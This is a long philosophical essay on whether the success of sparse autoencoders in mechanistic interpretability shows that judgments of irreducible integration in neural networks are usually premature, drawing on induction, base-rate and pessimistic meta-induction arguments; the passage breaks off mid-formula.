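# Does the success of sparse features show that judgments of irreducible integration in neural networks are usually premature?

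## What an integration verdict is, and the rule drawn from one reversal

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a single number, its activation. Training sets the weights from examples, so nobody designs the network's inner workings, and the people who built it often cannot explain how it reaches an answer. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain this by breaking the network into components and working out what each one does.

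Attempts to explain a neural network in terms of its components sometimes fail. This may be because nobody has found the right components yet, or because there are none. An *integration verdict* is the judgment that no set of parts with separate roles explains the system's behaviour, because what each part does depends on what all the others are doing.

People give such verdicts about brains as well as networks. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that some explanations in neuroscience don't use separable parts at all. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a recent verdict about networks, using a formal test that requires modules to preserve what the network does and to differ from one another in structure. A method named LBMask passed this test on BERT, a language model,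 but failed on AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic. The paper's conclusion attributes the difference to how networks represent information. Architectures decompose into modules when they keep the information about each class in its own local substructure, but not when they spread it out.

Our confidence in a verdict of irreducible integration should depend partly on whether earlier ones turned out to be right. One of them, about networks whose individual neurons made no sense, seems to have been wrong, and that could lead us to expect that the others are wrong too.

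### Dividing a system and assigning the pieces

In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) identified two strategies life scientists use to explain cells, genes and brains. *Decomposition* divides a system's activity into component operations, or the system itself into component parts. *Localization* assigns a component operation to a particular part. For example, we decompose the activity of a network that adds two-digit numbers if we split it into adding the units, working out the carry and adding the tens. We localize one of these operations if we claim that a particular group of forty neurons works out the carry.

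Both moves assume that the system has *near-decomposability*, meaning that its parts interact much more strongly within themselves than with each other. Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, traces the idea to Herbert Simon, the economist and cognitive scientist. Simon's example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between the rooms, and flimsy partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach the same temperature after a few hours, though the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature. Between those two points, a single temperature reading per room describes the building well enough.

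In symbols, let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ for each degree of difference between them. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large values of $r_{ij}$ fall into square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, and every value outside the blocks is below some small number $\varepsilon$. Near-decomposability is therefore a matter of degree, since it depends on how small an $\varepsilon$ one requires.

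It also depends on what the rows and columns stand for, and here networks differ from buildings. A cubicle is a cubicle, but nothing obliges an investigator to describe a network one neuron at a time. Suppose that each of two neurons feeds its activation back to itself with weight 1 and across to its neighbour with weight 0.9, with no further processing:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

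The pair looks entangled when described neuron by neuron, but the same system splits into two independent parts when described by the sum and the difference of the two activations. Each step multiplies the sum by 1.9 and the difference by 0.1, and neither affects the other. Real networks are not linear, so a change of description will rarely work this cleanly. Mathematicians call a choice of coordinates a basis, and the *neuron basis* uses the network's own hidden units, the neurons between input and output, as the parts of an explanation.

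### What the search for parts can turn up

Bechtel and Richardson distinguish explanations by how much structure they identify. *Simple localization*, or direct localization, attributes a whole activity to a single component. In a spam filter, this might be one neuron that carries the entire decision, so that silencing it stops the filter from flagging anything. Ylikoski objects that such explanations identify what produces the effect but leave open how, since the same question now arises about the component.

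*Complex localization* splits the activity into several operations and finds a different part for each, with the results flowing one way from input to output. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, describes a small network of this type that Jacobs, Jordan and Barto built in 1991. It had three subnetworks and a gating network that selected which of them would respond to a given input. The task was to report either where a letter was or which letter it was. In a simple version, the system learned during training to use a subnetwork without hidden units for location and one with hidden units for identity, though nobody had programmed this division.

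In an *integrated system*, the parts also feed back on each other. For example, suppose a network reads computer code symbol by symbol and has to close every bracket it opens. One group of neurons counts the open brackets. Another controls when the network writes a closing bracket, and its output lowers the first group's count. Neither group's activity over time can be understood without the other's, but it is still clear which group counts the brackets and which controls when to close them.

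An integrated system in this sense still consists of parts with tasks, so someone who finds one has not reached an integration verdict, despite the similar name. Bechtel says the components need only enough independence for us to say what each one does, and others may modulate it heavily. He attacks the "radical holism" of theorists who conclude from the brain's dense feedback that it has no components at all. *Discovering Complexity* likewise has separate chapters on "Integrated Mechanisms" and "'Emergent' Phenomena in Interconnected Networks".

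Burnston's *Getting over Atomism* sets a still higher bar for an integration verdict. Atomism is the demand that we be able to state a part's function with hardly any reference to the rest of the system. Complex systems often fail to meet that demand. But even if a part does different jobs in different contexts, we may still be able to say which part does what in each context. On this view, evidence that a component's role shifts with its surroundings refutes atomism but not decomposition. An integration verdict requires that the parts lack separate roles even when the context is fixed.

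### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A *polysemantic neuron* responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. Such neurons are common in trained networks, so a network can't be explained by assigning each neuron a single role. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that neurons and other obvious structural units often don't correspond to meaningful roles, and that researchers have therefore turned to more abstract or distributed parts.

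The leading explanation for this is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space. Activation space has one axis for each neuron in a layer, so a point in it is a state of the layer, and a direction is a particular mixture of neurons. A space with $n$ axes has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but vastly more at nearly right angles when $n$ is large. If each feature appears only occasionally, two overlapping features will seldom be present together, so the network can tolerate the interference.

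Polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause, but there are other possible causes. A network can multiply $x$ by $y$ using the identity $xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$. Some of its neurons will then respond to $x+y$, and an observer who varies $x$ and $y$ separately will find that these neurons respond to both. This happens because the network computes with the sum and difference of the two quantities, not because it has too few neurons to represent them separately.

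A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Write $x$ for the list of activations in a layer, $d_1, \dots, d_m$ for the dictionary's directions, each of length 1, and $z_j \ge 0$ for the amount of direction $j$ in the mixture. Leaving out a constant offset that many versions include, the SAE aims at

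$$x \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j$$

and training adjusts both the directions and the rule that computes the amounts so as to make

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{j} z_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} z_j$$

as small as possible on average. The first term is the reconstruction error. The other is a sparsity penalty, which charges for every direction used, at a price $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. *Sparse features* are the directions in the resulting dictionary, each meant to stand for one thing.

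For example, suppose two neurons represent three features: Hebrew text in direction $d_1 = (1, 0)$, DNA sequences in direction $d_2 = (0, 1)$, and legal language in direction $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Each feature is either absent or present at strength 2. Hebrew produces the activations $(2, 0)$, DNA produces $(0, 2)$, and legal language produces $(1.2, 1.6)$. Both neurons are polysemantic, because the first fires for Hebrew and legal language and the second fires for DNA and legal language.

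Suppose the SAE has found these three directions and the activations are $(1.2, 1.6)$. It can rebuild them exactly as either $2 d_3$ or $1.2 d_1 + 1.6 d_2$, so reconstruction error doesn't distinguish the two. The sparsity penalty is lower for the first, because its amounts add up to 2 rather than 2.8, so training favours the correct answer, which is legal language alone.

The penalty can fail, however, on a page with both Hebrew and DNA. The activations are $(2, 2)$, and the amounts in the true description, $2 d_1 + 2 d_2$, add up to 4. But $2.5 d_3 + 0.5 d_1$ gives the same activations with amounts that add up to only 3. The penalty therefore favours this second description, which represents the page as mostly legal language even though it contains none. The method relies on features seldom occurring together. Where they often do, it can produce a tidy dictionary but wrong descriptions.

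### The reversal and the rule

In the usual account, researchers tried to understand networks neuron by neuron but kept finding neurons that responded to a jumble of unrelated things, and it began to look as if a deep network had no units with separate roles. In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel doubted that a map of subcomponents would help much when the components were as tiny, simple and numerous as a deep network's neurons. Three years later, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model and extracted more than 4,000 features, which proved far easier to interpret than the neurons. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) cites this work and earlier work on circuits (groups of connected neurons that do a job jointly) against Creel's doubt, arguing that a network becomes much less opaque when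 researchers study units other than the single neuron. The usual conclusion is that the parts had been there all along and people had been looking at the wrong ones.

Creel's doubt, at least as Rabiza quotes it, is narrower than the verdict overturned in this story. Saying that a map of neurons would not help does not imply that the network has no parts, and "numerous" does not mean "mutually dependent".

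Even so, the episode suggests a general rule about integration verdicts. Such a verdict is *premature* if someone gives it before the search that would have found a decomposition. The *inductive rule* is that integration verdicts about trained networks are usually premature, so we should expect a new one to be overturned. This rule is a reconstruction of reasoning the episode invites. Rabiza does not state it, and neither does Burnston, whose position comes close. Burnston argues that the inference from complexity to the failure of decomposition is invalid. But an invalid argument can have a true conclusion, and the rule is about how often the conclusions are false.

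The reversal can seem to support any of three claims:

- **(a)** Every integration verdict is *defeasible*, that is, open to being overturned by later evidence.
- **(b)** Most integration verdicts about trained networks are premature.
- **(c)** An integration verdict is weak if it rests only on a failure to find parts in one chosen basis.

Claim (a) is true, and would be true even if sparse autoencoders had never worked. An integration verdict rules out every way of dividing the system, and nobody can try every way, so a verdict that rests on experiment always goes beyond its evidence. This is an instance of fallibilism, the view that any empirical belief might need correcting, and it applies equally to the belief that sparse features are a network's real parts. A mathematical proof that no decomposition exists would be different, though someone would still have to judge whether a given trained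 network meets the theorem's conditions. We can't infer how likely a verdict is to be overturned from the fact that it is open to correction, because even a correct verdict can stay open to correction forever.

Claim (b) is about a rate, so to assess it we need to count how many verdicts have been overturned in a collection that also includes those that haven't. Ylikoski offers some encouragement from biology, where most systems have turned out to be nearly decomposable enough for research to proceed. But people tend to give integration verdicts about systems that have resisted analysis, and these may well be decomposable less often than average. Ylikoski also warns that past success does not guarantee success in a new field, and that we should start to worry if attempts fail repeatedly. The two authors who described decomposition and localization did not expect them always to work either.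 *Network analyses in systems biology* recounts that their introduction to the 2010 edition of the book identifies complex biological networks, such as those with extensive feedback loops, as places where decomposability may not hold.

Part of claim (c), which concerns the evidence behind a verdict, follows from logic alone. The two coupled neurons above look inseparable in one basis and are fully separable in another, so failing to separate a system in one basis does not prove that it is inseparable in every basis. Bechtel makes a similar point with the Watt governor, a device that steadies a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning arms swings outward, and a linkage from the arms closes the steam valve. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder contrasted the governor with an imaginary computer program that would do the same job in distinct steps. He held that the governor, unlike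 the program, does not divide into components that each perform one operation. Bechtel replies that it clearly does, though the operations differ from the program's steps. The arms turn speed into an angle that the linkage can use, and the valve controls the steam.

The range of possible parts in a trained network is wide, too. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, count any structure that serves a specific function as a component, including circuits and distributed representations. Williams and colleagues go further and question whether a network has one true decomposition. They suggest that different divisions may suit different purposes, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception. If so, an integration verdict can fail in more ways, because a division that serves any one of these purposes well would count against it.

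Logic alone cannot settle how weak such evidence is, though. If nine in ten networks with separable parts looked jumbled neuron by neuron, as did every network without them, then someone who started at even odds and saw a jumble should move only from 50 to about 53 per cent in favour of integration. If just one in ten of the separable networks looked jumbled, the same observation would justify about 91 per cent. Which figure is closer to the truth is an empirical question about trained networks, so (b) and (c), unlike (a), depend on evidence.

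Claims (b) and (c) also lead to different responses to a new verdict. One example is the finding that architectures with distributed representations do not decompose into modules. Someone who believes (b) would discount it without examining the evidence. Someone who accepts only (c) would ask how the modules were searched for. LBMask is one method, and its failure to find modules becomes stronger evidence as other methods fail on the same networks.

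## What a single reversed verdict can support

Claim (b), that most integration verdicts about trained networks are premature, is about a rate, and the sparse autoencoder episode is one case. Even if that reversal was genuine, one case may be very weak evidence about a rate. How weak depends on what we believed beforehand, how the case came to our attention and what has happened to the other verdicts.

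### Estimating a rate from one case

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published a rule for predicting the next event from a record of past ones. Let $q$ be the unknown rate at which some kind of trial succeeds. Laplace assumed that every value of $q$ from 0 to 1 is equally probable before any evidence comes in, and that the trials are independent once $q$ is fixed. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then

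$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Laplace applied this to the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years long and put the odds on another sunrise at 1,826,214 to one.

If we count the reversal of an integration verdict as a success, we have one success in one trial, and the rule gives 2/3. But 2/3 is the mean of a very wide distribution. After one reversal, the probability that the rate lies below $x$ is $x^2$, so the central 95 per cent interval runs from $\sqrt{0.025}$ to $\sqrt{0.975}$, or about 0.16 to 0.99. The probability that the rate is below a half, which would make (b) false, is still one in four. The rule also gives 1/2 before anyone has looked at any verdicts, so most of the 2/3 doesn't come from the reversal.

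A different starting point gives a very different answer. Norton (2019), in *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly*, works out the rule for a whole family of starting distributions, or priors, in which the probability of each $q$ is proportional to $q^A(1-q)^B$. The probability of success on the next trial becomes

$$\frac{A+s+1}{A+B+n+2}$$

Laplace's rule is the case where $A$ and $B$ are both 0. Setting $A=0$ and $B=8$ gives a Beta(1,9) prior, which suits someone who expects about one verdict in ten to be reversed. A single reversal raises that estimate from 0.10 to only 2/11, or about 0.18, and raises the probability that the reversal rate is above a half from about 0.2 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Norton shows that a suitable choice of $A$ and $B$ will bring the estimate as close as one likes to any number between 0 and 1, however long the record.

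Norton concludes that Laplace's rule applies only where facts about the subject justify its assumptions. They would be justified if we drew a coin at random from an urn in which every bias is equally common and kept tossing it. They aren't justified for sunrises, because the earth either keeps turning or stops, so the trials are not independent. Norton also considers waking up alive. A man of 20 has woken about 7,300 times and a woman of 100 about 36,500 times, so by Laplace's rule the woman is more likely to wake tomorrow. But according to American mortality tables, she is about 300 times more likely to die before then.

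Integration verdicts may be correlated. If researchers judged a dozen networks inseparable for the same reason, a single discovery could overturn all twelve verdicts, and if the reason was sound, all twelve could stand. It would then be a mistake to treat them as twelve independent trials.

### How the reversal came to our attention

These calculations also assume that someone picked the verdict without knowing whether it had been reversed, but people discuss this verdict because it was reversed. Lawson (2009) illustrates the difference with an imaginary substance called plaxium. If we catch some robins and test their blood for plaxium, we learn how common plaxium is among robins. If we instead collect animals that have plaxium in their blood and count the robins, we learn how common robins are among those animals. Similarly, we can learn something about wrong verdicts from one we noticed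 because it was wrong, but much less about how often verdicts are wrong.

A reversed verdict is weaker evidence of a high reversal rate if we would have heard about any reversal than if we picked the verdict at random. Suppose the reversal rate is either 0.9 or 0.1, and we start at even odds between the two. If we pick one verdict at random and find that it was reversed, that result is nine times as probable under the high rate as under the low one, so the probability of the high rate rises to 90 per cent. Now suppose there are 20 independent verdicts and we would hear about any reversal among them. At least one reversal is practically certain under the high rate, and under the low rate its probability is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 0.88. The ratio is only about 1.14, so learning that at least one verdict was reversed raises the probability of the high rate from 50 to 53 per cent.

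| Verdicts among which we would have heard of a reversal | How many times more probable the news is on the high rate | Probability of the high rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 5 | 2.44 | 71% |
| 20 | 1.14 | 53% |
| 50 | 1.01 | 50% |

Someone who accepts (b) could reply that this verdict was prominent before anyone knew how it would turn out. If we would have discussed it either way, it is closer to a random draw, and the ratio is closer to 9. This is a fair reply, but prominent verdicts also attract more attempts to overturn them, so they may be overturned more often than obscure verdicts that are just as wrong.

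### Verdicts that nobody has overturned

A list of all the verdicts, including those still standing, would help show how often they are premature. If later work had overturned one of 20 and confirmed the other 19, that would be strong evidence that few are premature. But a verdict of integration is harder to confirm than to overturn, because one successful decomposition overturns it, while without a mathematical proof even a correct verdict can only remain unrefuted.

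Statisticians call a record censored when some of its outcomes are not yet known. In a medical trial that ends while most of the patients are alive, for example, the researchers know that these patients have survived so far but not how long they will live. If one of ten verdicts has been reversed, the reversal rate is 100 per cent of resolved cases and 10 per cent of all cases. The first figure is uninformative because a case can be resolved only by reversal, which makes the rate 100 per cent however reliable the verdicts are. The second counts the nine remaining verdicts as correct, though nobody has shown that they are.

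Let $p$ be the share of verdicts that are premature, and $f$ the chance that the work done so far would have exposed a premature one. We should then expect a share $p \times f$ of verdicts to have been reversed. That share would be one in ten if every verdict were premature and researchers had found a tenth of the missing decompositions, but also if only a tenth of verdicts were premature and researchers had found all the missing decompositions. To estimate $p$ from the share reversed, we therefore need to know how hard researchers have looked.

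A verdict that has not been reversed can therefore still be evidence that it was not premature. Suppose the odds that a verdict is premature start at even, and each year of serious work has a 20 per cent chance of finding a decomposition if there is one. If none has been found after ten years, the probability that the verdict is premature drops to about 10 per cent. If the yearly chance is only 2 per cent, because few people are trying or their methods are poor, the probability drops only to about 45 per cent. A defender of the inductive rule who assumes that every remaining verdict will eventually be reversed ignores this evidence and makes the rule untestable, since no record could count against it.

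### The pessimistic meta-induction

Philosophers of science have spent decades debating a similar inference, from a theory's success to its truth. Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true, since their success would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan (1981) replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* with a list of twelve successful theories whose central terms, according to current science, refer to nothing. The list includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston theory of chemistry, the caloric theory of heat and the optical aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Fresnel's version of the aether theory made the surprising prediction that the shadow of a circular disc would have a bright spot at its centre, and experiment confirmed it. Laudan guessed that for every successful theory whose terms do refer, one could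 find half a dozen whose terms do not.

Many readers conclude from Laudan's twelve examples of successful but false theories that today's successful theories are probably false as well. This argument, the pessimistic meta-induction, is an induction about the results of earlier inductions. The inference that judgments of irreducible integration are usually premature has the same form, but it starts from only one case.

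Some realists answer that the theories Laudan cited were not wholly false. Vickers (2013), in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, discusses the strategy of identifying the parts of a false theory that produced its success and arguing that those parts were approximately true. We can divide the reversed integration verdict in the same way. One part was that single neurons lack separate roles, and the usual account of sparse features accepts this. The other part was the inference that no other way of dividing the network would reveal separate roles either, and only this inference failed. A new verdict that does not rely on it has little in common with the part that was reversed.

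Other realists restrict their claim to "mature" sciences. Laudan objects that they tend to define a mature science as one whose later theories preserve the earlier ones, which makes the claim true by definition. Someone who defends integration verdicts by counting only those that followed a "thorough" search runs the same risk, unless they set the standard of thoroughness before they know the outcome.

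Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that the pessimistic induction fails even if Laudan's history is right. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, explain the problem with a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 test positive and only one of them is ill. Most positive results are wrong because the disease is rare, even though the test is quite good. Likewise, most successful theories of the past could have been false because true theories were rare, even if success was a good sign of truth.

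An integration verdict is also a kind of test result. Suppose investigators report integration for 95 per cent of networks that are integrated and for 5 per cent of those that are not. If 20 networks in 1,000 are integrated, 19 integration verdicts will be correct and 49 will be wrong, so about 72 per cent of integration verdicts will be wrong. If 500 in 1,000 are integrated, 475 will be correct and 25 wrong, an error rate of only 5 per cent. The investigators are equally careful in both cases, so a poor record on one kind of network need not carry over to another kind, where integration may be more common.

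One of Saatsi's (2005) two defences of Laudan in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* is that Lewis needs a count of theories that were both false and unsuccessful, and nobody knows which theories to include. The count might cover every proposal in every journal, or only those of eminent scientists. Verdicts of irreducible integration are also hard to count, because it is unclear whether a passing remark that a network is a hopeless tangle should be included.

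Saatsi also argues that Laudan was challenging the inference from success to truth, not estimating how many current theories are false. On this reading, Laudan assumes for the sake of argument that success reliably indicates truth. Most current theories are then true, so most past theories, which conflict with them, are false. But many of those past theories were successful too, so success is not a reliable sign of truth. If we read the sparse autoencoder episode in this way, it is evidence against inferring from unreadable neurons that a network has no parts. That supports claim (c), that evidence from a single basis is weak, but does not affect (b).

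Magnus and Callender go further than Lewis by also applying the base-rate objection to the realists' argument from success. They see no way to find out what share of theories are true, and if we could find out, we would not need either argument. They recommend giving up "wholesale" arguments about all theories in favour of "retail" arguments about particular things. Physicists accepted atoms because of evidence about atoms, such as Perrin's experiments of 1908, without arguing that most theories involving atoms turn out to be true. The equivalent here is to judge each integration verdict by the search behind it.

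Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that the base-rate objection assumes we draw theories at random from a population, an assumption we can't make in the realists' case. Henderson is defending the argument from success, but the point also limits how far a base rate can count against the inductive rule. If we know a good deal about a particular network, we can't treat it as a random member of the population, and the average for all networks is a poor guide to it. Researchers can also build a network with known parts and measure how often a method misses them. This is one way to estimate an error rate without waiting for reversals, and it has no equivalent in the history of science.

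The philosopher Moti Mizrahi objects that Laudan's theories are not a random sample, so we cannot generalize from them to theories as a whole. The objection applies even more strongly to a single verdict that people noticed because it was reversed. On Saatsi's reading, Laudan can avoid the objection because he is arguing against an inference, which requires only counterexamples. That defense doesn't work for a claim about most verdicts, which counterexamples alone cannot establish.

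Even a random sample of past cases would not be enough. Magnus and Callender compare it to pouring half the balls from one urn into another and drawing only from the second. Even if we draw fairly, we learn about the first urn only if both have the same mixture. We have particular reason to doubt that past and new integration verdicts are alike in this way, because researchers who know about superposition can try a sparse autoencoder before they give a verdict, which those who gave the earlier verdict could not do. Researchers learn from a reversal what they had failed to try, so their next verdict should be more reliable.

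Saatsi also discusses an objection from the philosopher Marc Lange. In Lange's example, a ten-seat board has changed its membership 240 times in ten years, and a new member infers that most of the board will soon be gone. But nine members may have stayed throughout, with every change occurring in the tenth seat. Saatsi answers that this affects predictions about which theories scientists will replace, whereas Laudan's conclusion is about whether success indicates truth. The inductive rule predicts that a new verdict will be reversed, so the objection applies to it. Even a long list of reversals would be weak evidence about other networks if they all concerned one layer of one type of language model.

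### Unconceived alternatives

P. Kyle Stanford, another philosopher of science, has a version of the pessimistic argument that is more favourable to the inductive rule. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, but they can rule out only the rivals they have thought of. Stanford argues from history, including Darwin's, Galton's and Weismann's theories of heredity, that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted the evidence of their time and that later scientists accepted.

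This argument applies especially well to integration verdicts. An investigator tries several ways of dividing a network, finds that none works and concludes that no other way would work either. But the investigator can't have ruled out treating overlapping directions as the parts if nobody has thought of doing so. Since the limitation is in the investigators, it may also affect their verdicts on other networks, even if the networks differ.

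There is a limit to what this can establish, however. Start at even odds that a network has separable parts, and let $u$ be the chance that, if it does, the right division is not among those the investigators tried. When everything they tried has failed, the probability that the network has parts is

$$\frac{u}{1+u}$$

With $u$ at 0.2, this is about 17 per cent, and with $u$ at 0.8 it is about 44 per cent. If the investigators were certain to miss the right division, it would be 50 per cent, the probability we started with. So unconceived alternatives can make a failed search worthless as evidence of integration, but they can't make it evidence of parts. To establish (b), we would need some other reason to think that most networks judged to be integrated are decomposable.

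One could also reply that investigators now have a longer list of alternatives, because a sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary and nobody has to think of each feature in advance. This reduces $u$, but not to zero, because the method can find only divisions in which the activations are sums of fixed directions. And if researchers already had the idea of overlapping directions, and the earlier search failed only because they lacked the computing power or the training method to find them, then that search was unfinished and the episode doesn't support Stanford's argument.

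### When one case is enough

Scientists sometimes have good reason to generalize from very few cases. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) compares inferring that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C because some do with inferring that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The inferences have the same form, but the first is secure and the second is weak. Norton argues that this is because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, while "wax" names many different mixtures of hydrocarbons. According to his theory, every good inductive inference depends on some fact of this kind about its subject, and no general rule can replace that fact.

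In her 1903 doctoral thesis, Marie Curie reported that crystals of radium chloride have the same form as those of barium chloride. She had at first prepared only a few tenths of a gram, yet other scientists accepted the statement for radium chloride in general. They did not also conclude that all radium chloride is in Paris, where some of her samples were. Norton explains that a century of work on crystals had shown which properties one could generalize. Each crystalline substance generally belongs to one of six systems, so a single good sample is enough to identify the system. But some substances crystallize in more than one way, and Curie took the risk that radium chloride was one of them.

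This also answers part of the random-sampling objection. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* describes the background fact as a reason, open to defeat, to believe that a sample is representative. Random selection can provide such a reason, but so can knowing that a group's members are alike.

A record of similar inferences might also support generalizing from a single case. Crooked Timber's *Induction on a Single Case* (2004) considers the inference from one's own sensations to other people's, which critics dismiss as induction from one case. The reply is that we have often inferred from our own bodies to other people's, about eyes, legs and internal fluids, and have usually been right. A defender of the inductive rule could cite a comparable record if explanations of why one network was hard to analyze had usually held for other networks.

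The sparse autoencoder episode would be like bismuth if failed searches for parts had a shared cause. When investigators fail to divide a trained network into parts, the reason would generally have to be that they are using the wrong units, while the network has separable features along other directions. One well-studied reversal could then support a conclusion about networks in general, without a random sample. But integration verdicts may have different causes. One network might have parts that lie in overlapping directions, another might have parts that a particular search method cannot detect, and a third might have no parts at all. "Integration verdict" would then be a label for unlike cases, as "wax" is a label for different substances.

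Even if superposition is common, it may not explain the new verdict. A network could have features in superposition and still resist division for another reason, such as the way those features interact. Superposition would also have to affect the kind of search behind the verdict. LBMask looks for modules, so its failure on a network may have nothing to do with why single neurons were hard to read.

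The reversal cannot show that such a shared cause exists, because it would have looked the same without one. On Norton's account, the quality of the inference depends on whether the fact holds, not on whether anyone knows it. The inductive rule could therefore be well founded even though this case does not establish that it is. The same condition applies to the opposite induction, which infers from the failure of past interpretability claims that the next one will fail too.

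### One case as an existence proof

Without any of these assumptions, a single case can show that unreadable neurons do not guarantee the absence of parts. One trained network with both unreadable neurons and parts that have separate roles is enough. We don't need to know whether we noticed the case because of its outcome, how many other verdicts there were, or how many were later reversed.

The earlier example of two coupled neurons proved the point algebraically, but it left open whether training ever produces a network like that. A real case shows that it does. It also gives investigators a method to try, so a new verdict of irreducible integration based only on single neurons is now harder to defend.

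A single reversed verdict shows that some separable networks have unreadable neurons, but not what share of separable networks do. How strongly unreadable neurons count as evidence of integration depends on that share.

An existence proof also fails if its one case is mistaken, whereas an estimate based on a hundred reversals would change little if a few were mistaken. For the proof to work, the sparse features must be parts of the network with separate roles in what it does, not just directions that people find easier to label than neurons.

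## The original case: polysemantic neurons and the sparse features found in them

The usual account depends on someone having looked at a network with uninterpretable neurons and judged that it had no parts. If nobody did, the success of sparse features overturned no such judgment. The people most likely to have made that judgment are the connectionists of the 1980s, who used neural networks as models of the mind, and the philosophers who wrote about them.

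### Whether anyone gave the verdict

One clear judgment of irreducible integration dates from 1990. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon described a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, trained to classify 16 sentences such as "Dogs have fur" as true or false. They argued that the network stored all 16 answers together across its weights, so it made no sense to ask which sentence's record had caused a given output. They considered the possibility that separate records existed but were hard to notice, and saw no reason to believe it.

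Sparse features have not reversed this verdict, because Ramsey, Stich and Garon were writing about facts stored in weights, whereas a sparse autoencoder divides activations, which change with every input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists as one of the method's limitations that it describes what goes into and comes out of a network's mechanisms, but not the mechanisms themselves. For example, finding a direction that is active on Hebrew text does not show that the network stores each fact about Hebrew separately.

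The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's view is harder to classify. In 1986 he showed that a change of basis translates between describing a network by its units and describing it by patterns spread over many units. In 1988 he argued that such patterns have parts, but only approximately. If we subtract the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee, the remainder represents coffee as it is found in a cup, touching porcelain. Starting from a can of coffee gives a different remainder. By Burnston's standard this is not an integration verdict, because a part whose role shifts with context can still have a definite role in each context.

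The word "distributed", which connectionists used for such patterns, is also ambiguous. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with four shapes that can each have four colours. A network could use 16 neurons, one for each combination. It could instead use four neurons for shape and four for colour, which is more distributed, though every neuron still has an obvious role. Or it could number the combinations in binary using four on-off neurons, in which case a single neuron might mean nothing by itself. A network can therefore use distributed representations and still have parts.

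Researchers who studied vision networks didn't say that the networks were irreducibly integrated. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the history of the idea, recounts that Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. That result is evidence against treating single neurons as the network's parts, but other directions in activation space could still be its parts.

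The leading discussion of polysemantic neurons in 2020 already included most of the later solution. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called such neurons a major challenge because, if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight has to stand for 25 possible connections. But they also defined features as directions, used the term "superposition", and hoped either to "unfold" networks into pure features or to train networks without polysemantic neurons.

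InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues note that one could imagine a network in which detecting cars and detecting dogs were "deeply intertwined". They thought this integrated explanation did not fit InceptionV1, because the network had built a pure car detector first and mixed it with the dog detectors afterwards.

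If this history is right, the case doesn't belong to the reference class of integration verdicts, so it doesn't count as a trial and Laplace's rule stays at its starting value of 1/2. It would instead be a technical obstacle that researchers already had a plan for, and success in overcoming such obstacles is little evidence of how often integration verdicts are wrong.

Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that many researchers were deeply sceptical of meaningful neurons. A defender of claim (b), that most integration verdicts about trained networks are premature, could cite this as evidence that the integration verdict was common even if few people wrote it down. But the sceptics they describe mostly held that networks respond to texture or to patterns people can't perceive, or that others had misread particular neurons. Those are claims about what the parts detect. A count of overturned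 judgments should also include one in favour of a decomposition. Early researchers often treated single neurons as the natural parts of a network, and polysemantic neurons counted against that.

Claim (c), that failing to find parts in one basis is weak evidence of integration, depends on what researchers found when they looked in other bases, not on whether anyone had judged the networks to be irreducibly integrated.

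### Superposition in networks with known features

Olah and colleagues had inferred superposition from a circuit in one vision network. Elhage and colleagues wanted to demonstrate it where they knew the features in advance, so they invented the features. Each input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, most of them zero, and each number is a feature. A small network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover it:

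$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

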